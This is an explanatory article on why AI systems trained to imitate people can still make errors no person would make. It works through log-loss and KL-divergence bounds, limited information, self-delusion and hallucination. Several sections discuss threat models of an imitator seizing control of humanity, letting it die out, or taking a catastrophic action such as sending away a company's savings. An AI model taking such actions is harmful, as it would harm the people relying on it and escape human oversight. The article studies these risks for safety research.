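# Non-human errors in AI systems that imitate people

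## What is an approximate imitator, and what is a non-human error?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act only from records of what people did, without anyone scoring its actions as good or bad. It suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to write down as a goal, such as grasping an object with a robot arm. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes its use in helicopter flight, self-driving cars, video games and text generation.

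An AI system that imitates people does so only approximately. It can match people closely on average and still make a non-human error, which means doing something no person would do in that situation. Such an error usually matters little when the system suggests replies to e-mail. It is far more serious when the system can take a catastrophic action, meaning one so harmful that it must not happen even once. Non-human errors also bear on a dispute in AI safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced AI trained purely to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, and their argument depends on how good the imitation is.

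### Learning to answer a clerk's e-mails

Suppose a company wants software to answer the e-mails that one of its clerks now answers. It has several years of the clerk's mail, each incoming message paired with the reply. The clerk is the demonstrator, the person whose behavior the company wants to copy. The imitator is the model that learns to predict the clerk's reply and then sends its prediction. Researchers call this approach behavioral cloning.

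As Cohen and Hutter describe training, for each example in turn, the model receives a past situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the action the person took more probable.

Take one message, in which a customer asks to pay an invoice a week late. Say that the clerk would agree 70% of the time, promise to ask the manager 25% of the time, and refuse 5% of the time. After training, the imitator gives these replies probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8%, and leaves 2% for everything else it could write. The usual penalty, the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what the clerk did. If the clerk agreed, the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the clerk refused, it is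 −ln 0.08, about 2.53 nats. The imitation loss is the average of such penalties, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) writes as

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the demonstrator's action and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the imitator gave it.

For the late invoice the average comes to 0.785 nats. A perfect copy of the clerk would still score 0.746, because the clerk is not wholly predictable. The remaining 0.039 nats are the excess loss, and they equal the KL divergence from the clerk to the imitator, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

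$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *p* stands for the clerk's probabilities and *q* for the imitator's. Each term is weighted by the clerk's probability, so a reply that the clerk never sends adds nothing directly to the sum. The loss would be the same whether the imitator's stray 2% consisted of polite small talk or offers to send the customer company money. If *p* and *q* were swapped, the divergence would be infinite, because the imitator gives some probability to replies that the clerk never sends.

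Much of the theory of imitation assumes realizability, which means that one of the models the learner could end up with matches the demonstrator exactly. When that assumption fails, theorists call it misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give some ordinary ways this can happen. The model may be too small to represent the variety of all the text on the internet, or the demonstrator may have acted on information that the model never receives.

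### Language models as imitators

A base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, is an imitator in this sense. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Rohatgi and colleagues formally treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavioral cloning. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the log loss of the passage is the sum of the log losses of its tokens.

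Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to the word "imitator". Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting human text is a different and harder task than producing it. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict how the experiment came out. A model also has to predict the slips that people make without trying. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if such models came to think as humans do. Some commenters replied that the training task does not determine what the trained model is. The word "imitator" still fits, since a model that writes by sampling from its own predictions imitates people in its output, however it works internally. But if Yudkowsky is right about how such models think, there is less reason to expect that a failed prediction will resemble a human failure.

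Today's deployed assistants are only partly imitators. Developers start with a base model and then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for straying from a purely predictive base model. The penalty limits how far reward moves the model away from imitation.

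The share of reward-based training has grown. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers mainly scaled up text prediction from 2018 to 2023, and have since shifted massively towards reinforcement learning on top of the pretrained model. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. The text that models learn to predict is also no longer all human. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists synthetic data in the training material, along with internet text and other datasets. Findings about pure imitators therefore may not hold for deployed assistants.

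### The human range

The human range is the set of behaviors that some demonstrator would produce with non-negligible probability in the same situation, given the same information. A non-human error is a mistaken output outside this range.

A real case occurred during the development of Google's Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to e-mails. *Computer, respond to this email* (Google Research, 2015) reports that an early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in response to seemingly anything. The system had been trained to generate likely replies, and "I love you" is so common in e-mail that it was a safe choice when the system was unsure. The team fixed this by adjusting each candidate's score for how common the reply was in general, which favored replies that fitted the particular message.

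People write these words constantly, but not to a colleague who has asked about a meeting, so the human range has to be defined for each situation. According to Business Insider, the software also treated "Sent from my iPhone" as a good reply. iPhones add that line to outgoing mail by default, so here the model had learned to copy text that a phone, not a person, had added.

Many wrong replies are human errors. If the clerk keeps quoting last year's shipping rate, an accurate imitator will quote it too, about as often. Better imitation will not remove this error, because the target is whatever the demonstrator does. Foster and colleagues stress that their theory does not assume the demonstrator acts optimally.

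An output can also be rare among humans because it is better than what people usually do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Google put the chance of a human playing its 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture traces to AlphaGo's own calculations. By that estimate, a perfect imitator of human players would have chosen the move about once in 10,000 tries. The move was not an error, because it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo was also not a pure imitator. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself.

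The same match shows that the range has no sharp edge. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance by Google's figures, yet a human played it. Rarity alone therefore cannot distinguish a non-human move from an inspired human one. "Non-negligible" needs a threshold, which will depend on how often the situation comes up and what is at stake.

The comparison is also fair only if the person and the model have the same information. Suppose that the clerk checks the ledger before writing "Your payment arrived on Tuesday", while the imitator is given only the e-mails. The imitator will learn that such replies name a day, and it will make one up. Compared with a clerk who has the ledger, it seems to have made an ordinary mistake about a date. But a clerk without the ledger would have offered to check, so the invented day is a non-human error, unless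 some clerks make up a day too. Missing information can also make a model look stranger than it is. If the mail software cuts off half of a message, a person who read only the remaining half might have written the same baffling answer as the model.

In a related philosophical concept, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, call an error "strange" if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if it would strike people as radically wrong. Their example, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is a man called Roger who labels photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Non-human errors do not require a subtle change in the input, since "I love you" came in answer to ordinary mail.

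The part of their argument that applies here is about counting errors. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI that is right in 990, and they deny that the higher count alone makes the AI's verdict better justified. People know roughly what a doctor's mistakes are like and can allow for them, but the AI's ten mistakes could be of any kind.

To call an error non-human, one needs to know what people do with the same question, because an error can look odd and still be human. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) come close to identifying non-human errors by how odd they look. They observe that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows, and that someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. A language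 model, they write, might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident either way. They offer no measurements for this. They also note that some odd behavior turns out to be human. For example, small changes in wording can swing the answers to opinion polls as well as a chatbot's answers.

### The safety argument

Cohen and Hutter apply this kind of comparison to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well, so it is very unlikely to do this.

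Cohen and Hutter think this shifts the burden of proof. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which they regard as a fundamentally safe target, so they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should defend every step of the scenario. Most of the paper consists of replies to six such scenarios. Their conclusion applies only to imitators, and they still worry about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because training makes those agents as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

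After a link to Cohen and Hutter's preprint appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter named Matthew agreed that imitation is likely safe but objected that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to. History offers no data on how people behave when they have that option, so nobody has observed the human range for that situation. Another participant answered that most people stop caring about extra wealth and power well before that point, and that the vast majority would not want extinction in any case. Matthew was also fairly confident that most people would not want extinction, but thought that many would seize enormous wealth without others' consent if they could. The objection weakens the first half of the argument, about taking control, much more than the second.

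Even if people with such power would hold back, the argument also assumes that the imitator would. Its only reason for this is that an advanced imitator imitates well. But training measures imitation quality as an average over the situations in which demonstrators acted, while safety depends on particular situations, perhaps very rare ones, where one wrong action is enough to cause disaster. The argument needs separate support for the premise that an imitator that does well on average also does well in those situations. Suppose the company's imitator answers 50,000 e-mails a year and copies the clerk perfectly, except that each reply has a 1 in 50,000 chance of sending the company's savings to a stranger. Its excess loss is about 0.00002 nats per e-mail, but it has about a 63% chance of emptying the account within the year.

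## What does a low average imitation loss guarantee?

A low excess loss limits how often an imitator produces outputs that the demonstrator never produces. If the excess loss is ε nats, the total probability of such outputs is at most 1 − exp(−ε). For small losses this limit is almost equal to the loss, so 0.001 nats allows about 0.1%. The clerk's imitator that had a 1 in 50,000 chance of sending away the company's savings is exactly at this limit, with an excess loss of 0.00002 nats.

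### The bound for one decision

For a given situation, let B be the set of outputs that the demonstrator never produces. As before, *p* stands for the demonstrator's probabilities and *q* for the imitator's, so *p*(B) = 0. Let β = *q*(B), the probability that the imitator produces an output in B.

Now sort all outputs into two groups, those in B and those not in B, and ignore everything else about them. The KL divergence splits exactly into a part between the groups and a part within them:

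$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{G} p(G)\ln\frac{p(G)}{q(G)} \;+\; \sum_{G} p(G)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid G)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid G)\big)$$

Here *G* runs over the two groups. The second sum is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so leaving it out cannot increase the total. Merging outputs into groups therefore cannot increase the divergence.

The demonstrator lands outside B with probability 1 and the imitator with probability 1 − β. The term for B counts as zero, because *p*(B) is zero. What remains of the first sum is ln(1/(1 − β)), and it cannot exceed the whole excess loss:

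$$-\ln(1-\beta) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta \le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}$$

In the late-invoice example, the excess loss was 0.039 nats, so the imitator could have given at most 3.8% probability to replies that the clerk never sends. It gave them 2%, which accounts for −ln 0.98, or about 0.020 nats, of the excess loss. The other 0.019 nats came from getting the proportions of the clerk's three real replies wrong.

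The ceiling is an upper bound on non-human error and does not show that any occurs. Another imitator might agree to the late payment 57% of the time, promise to ask the manager 33% of the time and refuse 10% of the time. Its excess loss would be 0.040 nats, slightly worse than the previous imitator's, even though it never sends a reply that the clerk would not send. An imitator could instead divert a fixed share of its probability to B and otherwise copy the clerk's proportions perfectly. That imitator would reach the ceiling exactly, so nobody can prove a lower ceiling from the excess loss alone.

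The bound also holds for averages over many situations, because the curve 1 − exp(−ε) flattens as ε grows, so its average over situations never exceeds its value at the average ε. With an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per decision, up to about 1,000 of every million decisions may be non-human. The bound does not limit how these are distributed, so they could all occur in one rare kind of situation.

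### When the demonstrator does it rarely

People seldom do a thing literally never, and the human range leaves out behavior of negligible probability as well as behavior of none. So let the demonstrator produce B with a small probability δ. The same merging argument now gives

$$\delta\ln\frac{\delta}{\beta} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-\beta} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

No simple formula gives β here, but a computer can solve for it quickly. At an excess loss of 0.001 nats, the imitator can produce B at a rate of at most about 1,000 per million decisions if the demonstrator never does. That limit rises only to about 1,007 if the demonstrator produces B once per million decisions, and to about 3,140 if the demonstrator produces it 1,000 times per million.

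In the second case, the imitator can raise the probability of B more than twice as far as it could when the demonstrator never produced B. Exaggerating a human failing adds less log loss than inventing a new one. If the clerk insults one customer in 1,000, an imitator that insults two in 1,000 incurs about 0.0003 nats of extra loss. If the clerk never insults anyone, an imitator that insults one in 1,000 incurs an extra 0.001 nats.

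For a formula that can be worked by hand, there is the squared Hellinger distance, which Foster and colleagues use in their theory of imitation. It adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities, and it never exceeds the KL divergence. It leads to a slightly looser ceiling:

$$\beta \le \left(\sqrt{\delta}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

With δ and ε both at 0.001 this gives 4,000 per million, against the exact 3,140.

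### From single tokens to whole texts

A language model makes one decision per token, but a reader usually cares about the whole text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the rule connecting them. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the contexts that the demonstrator's own writing produces, so excess losses add up along the text. The same sum works for a robot or a clerk's software, because the world's responses have the same probabilities whoever is acting and so cancel out of the probability ratio in the divergence.

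If B is the set of 1,000-token texts that contain something no demonstrator would write, an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat, and the model's probability of producing a text in B is at most 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 10 nats and the limit is above 99.99%, which guarantees almost nothing. The same arithmetic applies to the example of the emptied bank account, where 0.00002 nats per e-mail adds up to 1 nat over 50,000 e-mails.

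| Excess loss per token | Total for 1,000 tokens | Ceiling on non-human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 nats | 0.000001 nats | 1 in a million |
| 0.00001 nats | 0.01 nats | 1% |
| 0.001 nats | 1 nat | 63% |
| 0.01 nats | 10 nats | above 99.99% |

Quite ordinary behavior can reach these ceilings. Aboulalaâ assumes, for illustration, that the implausible tokens at each step have a combined probability of 3%. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is nearly 1. An imitator that made such slips independently and was otherwise perfect would meet the whole-text ceiling exactly. The ceiling covers the first slip and anything that follows from it, but we can't tell from the loss how badly the imitator does when it has to continue from its own mistake.

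The total KL divergence often grows with the length of the text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) proves that for some simple models the total excess loss grows in proportion to length, and it reports the same growth in models trained on a graph-reasoning task. A large total can come from non-human texts, but it can also come from human texts to which the imitator gives far too little probability.

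Foster and colleagues' main tool gives a ceiling that does not depend on length. Suppose that the learner picks the best-scoring model from a finite list of M candidates, after seeing *n* complete demonstrations, and that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly. Then, with confidence 1 − η, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole texts is at most

$$\frac{2\ln(M/\eta)}{n}$$

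The probability of texts that the demonstrator never writes cannot exceed this distance, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, however long the texts are.

The difficulty is that M, the number of candidate models, is very large. Aboulalaâ gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, the formula would require about 240 trillion texts to lower the ceiling to 1 in 1,000. Counting candidates is a crude measure of what a model can learn, and far fewer texts may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would then need a different argument. The formula also assumes realizability. Aboulalaâ treats misspecification, where that assumption fails, as the general case for language models, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the guarantee then fails too. Even if the list contains a model close to the demonstrator,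 training on log loss can select one whose distance from the demonstrator grows with the length of the text.

### Why omissions cost more than additions

Log loss depends only on the probability the imitator gave to what the demonstrator did. The loss is therefore large whenever a person takes an action to which the imitator gave almost no probability. Giving probability to actions no person takes raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving a little less for the actions people do take.

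The clerk refuses a late payment 5% of the time. Suppose an imitator gives refusals a probability of one in a million and keeps the clerk's other replies in proportion. Its excess loss is about 0.49 nats. If it gave refusals no probability, its loss would be infinite. A second imitator keeps all of the clerk's replies in proportion but gives 5% of its probability to replies the clerk would never send. Its excess loss is 0.05 nats, about a tenth of the first imitator's 0.49.

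This can lead training to select what looks like the worse model. Suppose one candidate copies the clerk perfectly, except that it can never produce a certain sentence that the clerk writes once in a million e-mails. Another candidate can write everything the clerk writes but produces gibberish half the time. The gibberish adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the second candidate's average loss. Once the rare sentence appears in the data, the first candidate's loss is infinite, so training selects the second.

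*The Coverage Principle* contains a more encouraging result about omissions. Chen and colleagues measure a model's coverage by the share of the demonstrator's outputs that the model makes at least N times less probable than the demonstrator does, so a smaller share is better. They prove that text prediction can achieve good coverage from less data than it needs for a low total excess loss. This matters when a grader picks the best of N attempts, because only one attempt needs to be good. But the candidate that writes gibberish half the time has perfect coverage for every N above 2, because it gives each real reply exactly half the demonstrator's probability. A grader can discard the gibberish, but a system that acts on its first attempt would act on gibberish half the time.

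The KL divergence with *p* and *q* swapped has the opposite bias. It averages over the imitator's outputs instead of the demonstrator's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

As in the late-invoice example, any probability on an output that the demonstrator never produces makes this divergence infinite, so it would be infinite for the half-gibberish candidate. Leaving out a rare human behavior adds almost nothing to the divergence, which would be about 0.000001 nats for the candidate that lacks one sentence.

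*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) used this contrast to explain why text-generating networks of the time produced sequences unlike anything in their data. When a model is too simple to fit the data, minimizing the usual divergence makes it able to produce everything seen in the data, but also things never seen there. Minimizing the reverse divergence instead makes the model avoid unrealistic outputs, though it may leave out whole classes of real behavior.

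The reverse divergence sets a much lower ceiling only for behavior that the demonstrator never produces. The table compares the two ceilings, in cases per million decisions, at a divergence of 0.001 nats.

| Demonstrator produces B | Ceiling, usual direction | Ceiling, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,007 | 226 |
| 1,000 | 3,140 | 2,720 |

If one person in a million would take the catastrophic action, an imitator with a reverse divergence of 0.001 nats could still take it about 226 times as often.

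Developers cannot train directly on the reverse divergence, because computing it requires the probability that a person would have produced each of the imitator's outputs, and they only have a record of what people did produce. If they used that record in place of the probabilities, the model would have to give zero probability to everything outside its training examples and could not generalize, as *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) explains.

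The penalty that developers apply during reinforcement learning does use the reverse direction of the divergence, but it compares the model with the base model instead of with people. Cohen and colleagues point out that imitation training can be relied on to make only the usual divergence small, and that a model that stays close to an imitator need not stay close to the people the imitator copies.

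An easier remedy for additions is to drop the least probable tokens when the model writes. Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling, which has become the default method in chat systems. At each step, the system keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to make up 90% or 95% of the probability, and draws from those. This removes most stray tokens but causes some omissions. The trimmed model would score terribly on log loss, since a single human token outside the kept set makes the loss infinite. Trimming also doesn't remove non-human actions to which the model gives a high probability.

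### Excess loss cannot be read off a test

Every ceiling so far depends on the excess loss, which developers do not measure. They measure test loss, the average log loss on human behavior held out of training. Test loss is the excess loss plus the demonstrator's own unpredictability, and for most human behavior nobody knows how large that unpredictability is.

For the late invoice, the company would see a test loss of 0.785 nats, but not that 0.746 of this came from the clerk's unpredictability. Chen and colleagues note that the total loss is still an upper bound on the excess loss, since the unpredictable part is never negative. It is a poor substitute here, because putting 0.785 into the formula gives a ceiling of 54%, while the true excess loss of 0.039 gives 3.8%.

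If the same message arrived hundreds of times, the company could count the clerk's replies and estimate how unpredictable they are. But most e-mails arrive once, and most passages of text have only ever had one continuation. Chen and colleagues mention an exception for imitators whose demonstrator is another model, because that model's probabilities can be looked up.

Even if the company knew how unpredictable the clerk is, its estimate of the average loss would still have sampling error. In the invoice example, the penalties vary so much between replies that the company would need about 950,000 test replies to estimate the average loss to within 0.001 nats.

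The same limits apply to the losses that leading developers have begun to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. The post included OpenAI's own record for 13 models, tested on a fixed set of the company's code that none of them had trained on. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026.

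Comparing models' losses on the same code gives a lower bound on excess loss. The code's unpredictability is the same for every model, so any difference in loss is an equal difference in excess loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-3.5's excess loss was therefore at least 0.23, while the later model's could be between zero and 0.76. If a successor reaches 0.70, as OpenAI expects, the later model's excess loss was at least 0.06. If these figures are in nats per token, that is at least 60 nats over 1,000 tokens, which makes the ceiling on non-human texts useless.

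A lower loss from a better model can prove that an older model was imperfect. A test loss can prove that a model is nearly perfect only if the loss is close to zero, and most human writing is too unpredictable for any model to achieve that. The published losses also describe only base models. Kaplan (2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

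### What a clean test can establish

The company could count failures directly instead of relying on the loss. It would run the imitator on *n* e-mails and have someone check every reply for non-human errors. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So if the checker finds no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

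A clean run of 10,000 e-mails puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate. An imitator that sends away the savings once in 50,000 replies would pass this test 82% of the time. To lower the bound to 1 in 50,000, the company would need a clean run of 150,000 e-mails, which is three years of the clerk's mail. Even then, the imitator could have a 63% chance of emptying the account within a year. Bringing that yearly risk below 1% would take a clean run of about 15 million e-mails, or 300 years of mail.

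The 3/*n* rule also gives an upper bound, so an imitator that passes may have no faults. The rule assumes that the test e-mails are a random sample of those the imitator will meet in use, and that the checker recognizes every failure. A test on last year's e-mails gives little evidence about how the imitator will handle a kind of message that first arrives next year.

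## Why would an imitator do something no person would do?

Non-human errors have several causes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides an imitator's error into three parts. Optimization error arises when training fails to find the best available model, and more computation can reduce it. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations, and more data can reduce it. Misspecification error arises when no available model matches the demonstrator, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it.

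### Unequal abilities

Some imitators cannot do what the demonstrator does. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the person's failure almost exactly.

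By many natural measures, the robot that imitates this person most closely is one that fails every time. One such measure is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a given trial. The person never stacks slowly, so the two match only when both fail. The person fails in 5% of trials, so a robot that always fails matches the person 5% of the time. A robot that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest matches the person only 0.25% of the time.

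Log loss gives the same ranking. Both robots' losses are infinite if neither can ever stack the blocks in 3 seconds, so suppose each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so by luck. Both then get the same large penalty when the person succeeds, and their penalties differ only when the person fails. The robot that always fails gave that outcome a probability of almost 1, so its penalty is close to zero. The useful robot, which stacks the blocks slowly, gave it 5%, so its penalty is about 3 nats. Since the person fails in one trial out of 20, the useful robot's average loss is 0.15 nats higher.

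A person might fail on any one attempt, but no competent person would fail every time. The trainer would prefer that the system succeed slowly, but the person never demonstrates this. Christiano concludes that imitation does not guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people would not even want that guarantee. The outcome depends on how the system approximates a goal it cannot meet. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior, though maximization has its own dangers.

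A faster arm would help this robot, but more demonstrations would not. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe similar gaps between people and machines. A robot without a sense of touch may be unable to fit a peg into a hole as deftly as a person, and a humanoid that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball should learn a layup instead. For one algorithm, they prove that the gap in performance is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second is proportional to the distance between the demonstrator and the closest model the learner can represent, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. They also argue that the learner cannot tell from recordings which substitutes are harmless, so it has to try actions to find out.

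Sometimes the error comes from a limitation of the model that a better model would not have. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, discuss trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence does not have this problem.

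When Kalai and colleagues recently asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Other models gave answers as high as 7. Language models receive words as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and counted one D.

### Missing information

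An AI that imitates a person can behave in non-human ways when the person has information the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives an example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. An agent can open a door straight away or listen for the tiger first. The expert already knows where the gold is and so never listens. In the records, the expert opens each door half the time, so an imitator without the expert's knowledge opens one at random. A sensible person who didn't know where the tiger was would listen first. Christiano expected little trouble from this difference in inputs, because the AI could predict the person's behavior from whatever inputs it does have. In this example, the imitator opens a door at random because it makes that kind of prediction.

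Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. Let *s* be the full situation and *o* the part of it that the imitator receives. The imitator with the lowest possible loss follows

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

which is the demonstrator's behavior averaged over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* gives an equivalent description. Drawing an action from this average is the same as first drawing a guess about the hidden facts, and then acting as confidently as a person who had observed them. This is how the clerk's imitator comes to name a payment day without access to the ledger.

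Such an imitator can have an excess loss of zero. Its outputs match the recorded frequencies perfectly, so more data and capacity would not change its behavior. The limit on how often it produces outputs that the demonstrator never produces does not prevent the error either, because the clerk does write "Your payment arrived on Tuesday" in reply to e-mails just like this one.

Only the missing information would help. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that developers are unlikely to supply all of it, because people leave so much unsaid and the imitator gives no sign when the developers forget something. The same problem can arise when the person and the imitator have the same information but one is better at using it. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so the imitator will rarely use one either, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

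Developers run into this when one language model teaches another. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a teacher that can see a reference solution with a student that cannot. When both continued from attempts that had gone wrong, in a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached a correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. Under the usual KL divergence, the best student matches the teacher's average over the possible references, and no update to the student can remove the remaining loss.

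Averaging at least leaves the student uncertain, whereas training on the reverse divergence can make it overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that the student then copies the teacher's certainty without the teacher's evidence, and may report 99% confidence in an answer it has no good grounds for.

### Self-delusion

A guess does more damage if the imitator then treats it as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. But when the model has to choose, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although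 the real chance is 50%.

The mistake comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, the location of the prize), *a* the action and *o* what happens next. After watching the expert, the model should update its probabilities like this:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor *P*(*a* | θ) belongs there because the expert knew θ, so the expert's choice is evidence about θ. When the model chooses without access to θ, its choice provides no such evidence, and the factor should be dropped. A model that conditions on its own past actions as if the expert had taken them still includes the factor.

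Ortega and colleagues also tested a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But the imitator also counts its own choice as if the demonstrator had made it, which multiplies the same odds by six, so they double after a loss.

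In one run of 20 rounds, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of them, although it was not the best machine and paid out only five times. In a second run it also settled mostly on a wrong machine, and it found the right one only in the third. The researchers then made three runs without the faulty factor. The imitator chose the best machine in 14 of the 15 final rounds, counting the last five of each run.

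For a chatbot, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. A chatbot that treats its own output as evidence is more likely to repeat it, which may contribute to the repetitive text language models sometimes produce.

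According to Ortega and colleagues, a more expressive model or more data won't remove this bias as long as the demonstrator's choices depend on something hidden from the model. One remedy is to have the demonstrator say, during training, what they would do in the situations that the model's own actions have led to. Recordings cannot provide this, and the researchers left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. The other remedy is to give the model observations that reveal most of what the demonstrator knew, which makes the bias negligible.

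### Facts that appear only once

A fact can also be missing from the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a good predictor of text will invent some facts even if all its training data is true. The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem applies to models that are calibrated, in the sense that the statements they produce with a given probability also occur, on average, with that probability in human text.

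Some of the facts in any new sample of human text will be absent from the training data. A standard estimate of their share, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to devote about that share of its output to statements it has never seen. Nothing in the data tells it which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. Nearly all of that share therefore goes to falsehoods, which gives

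$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration}$$

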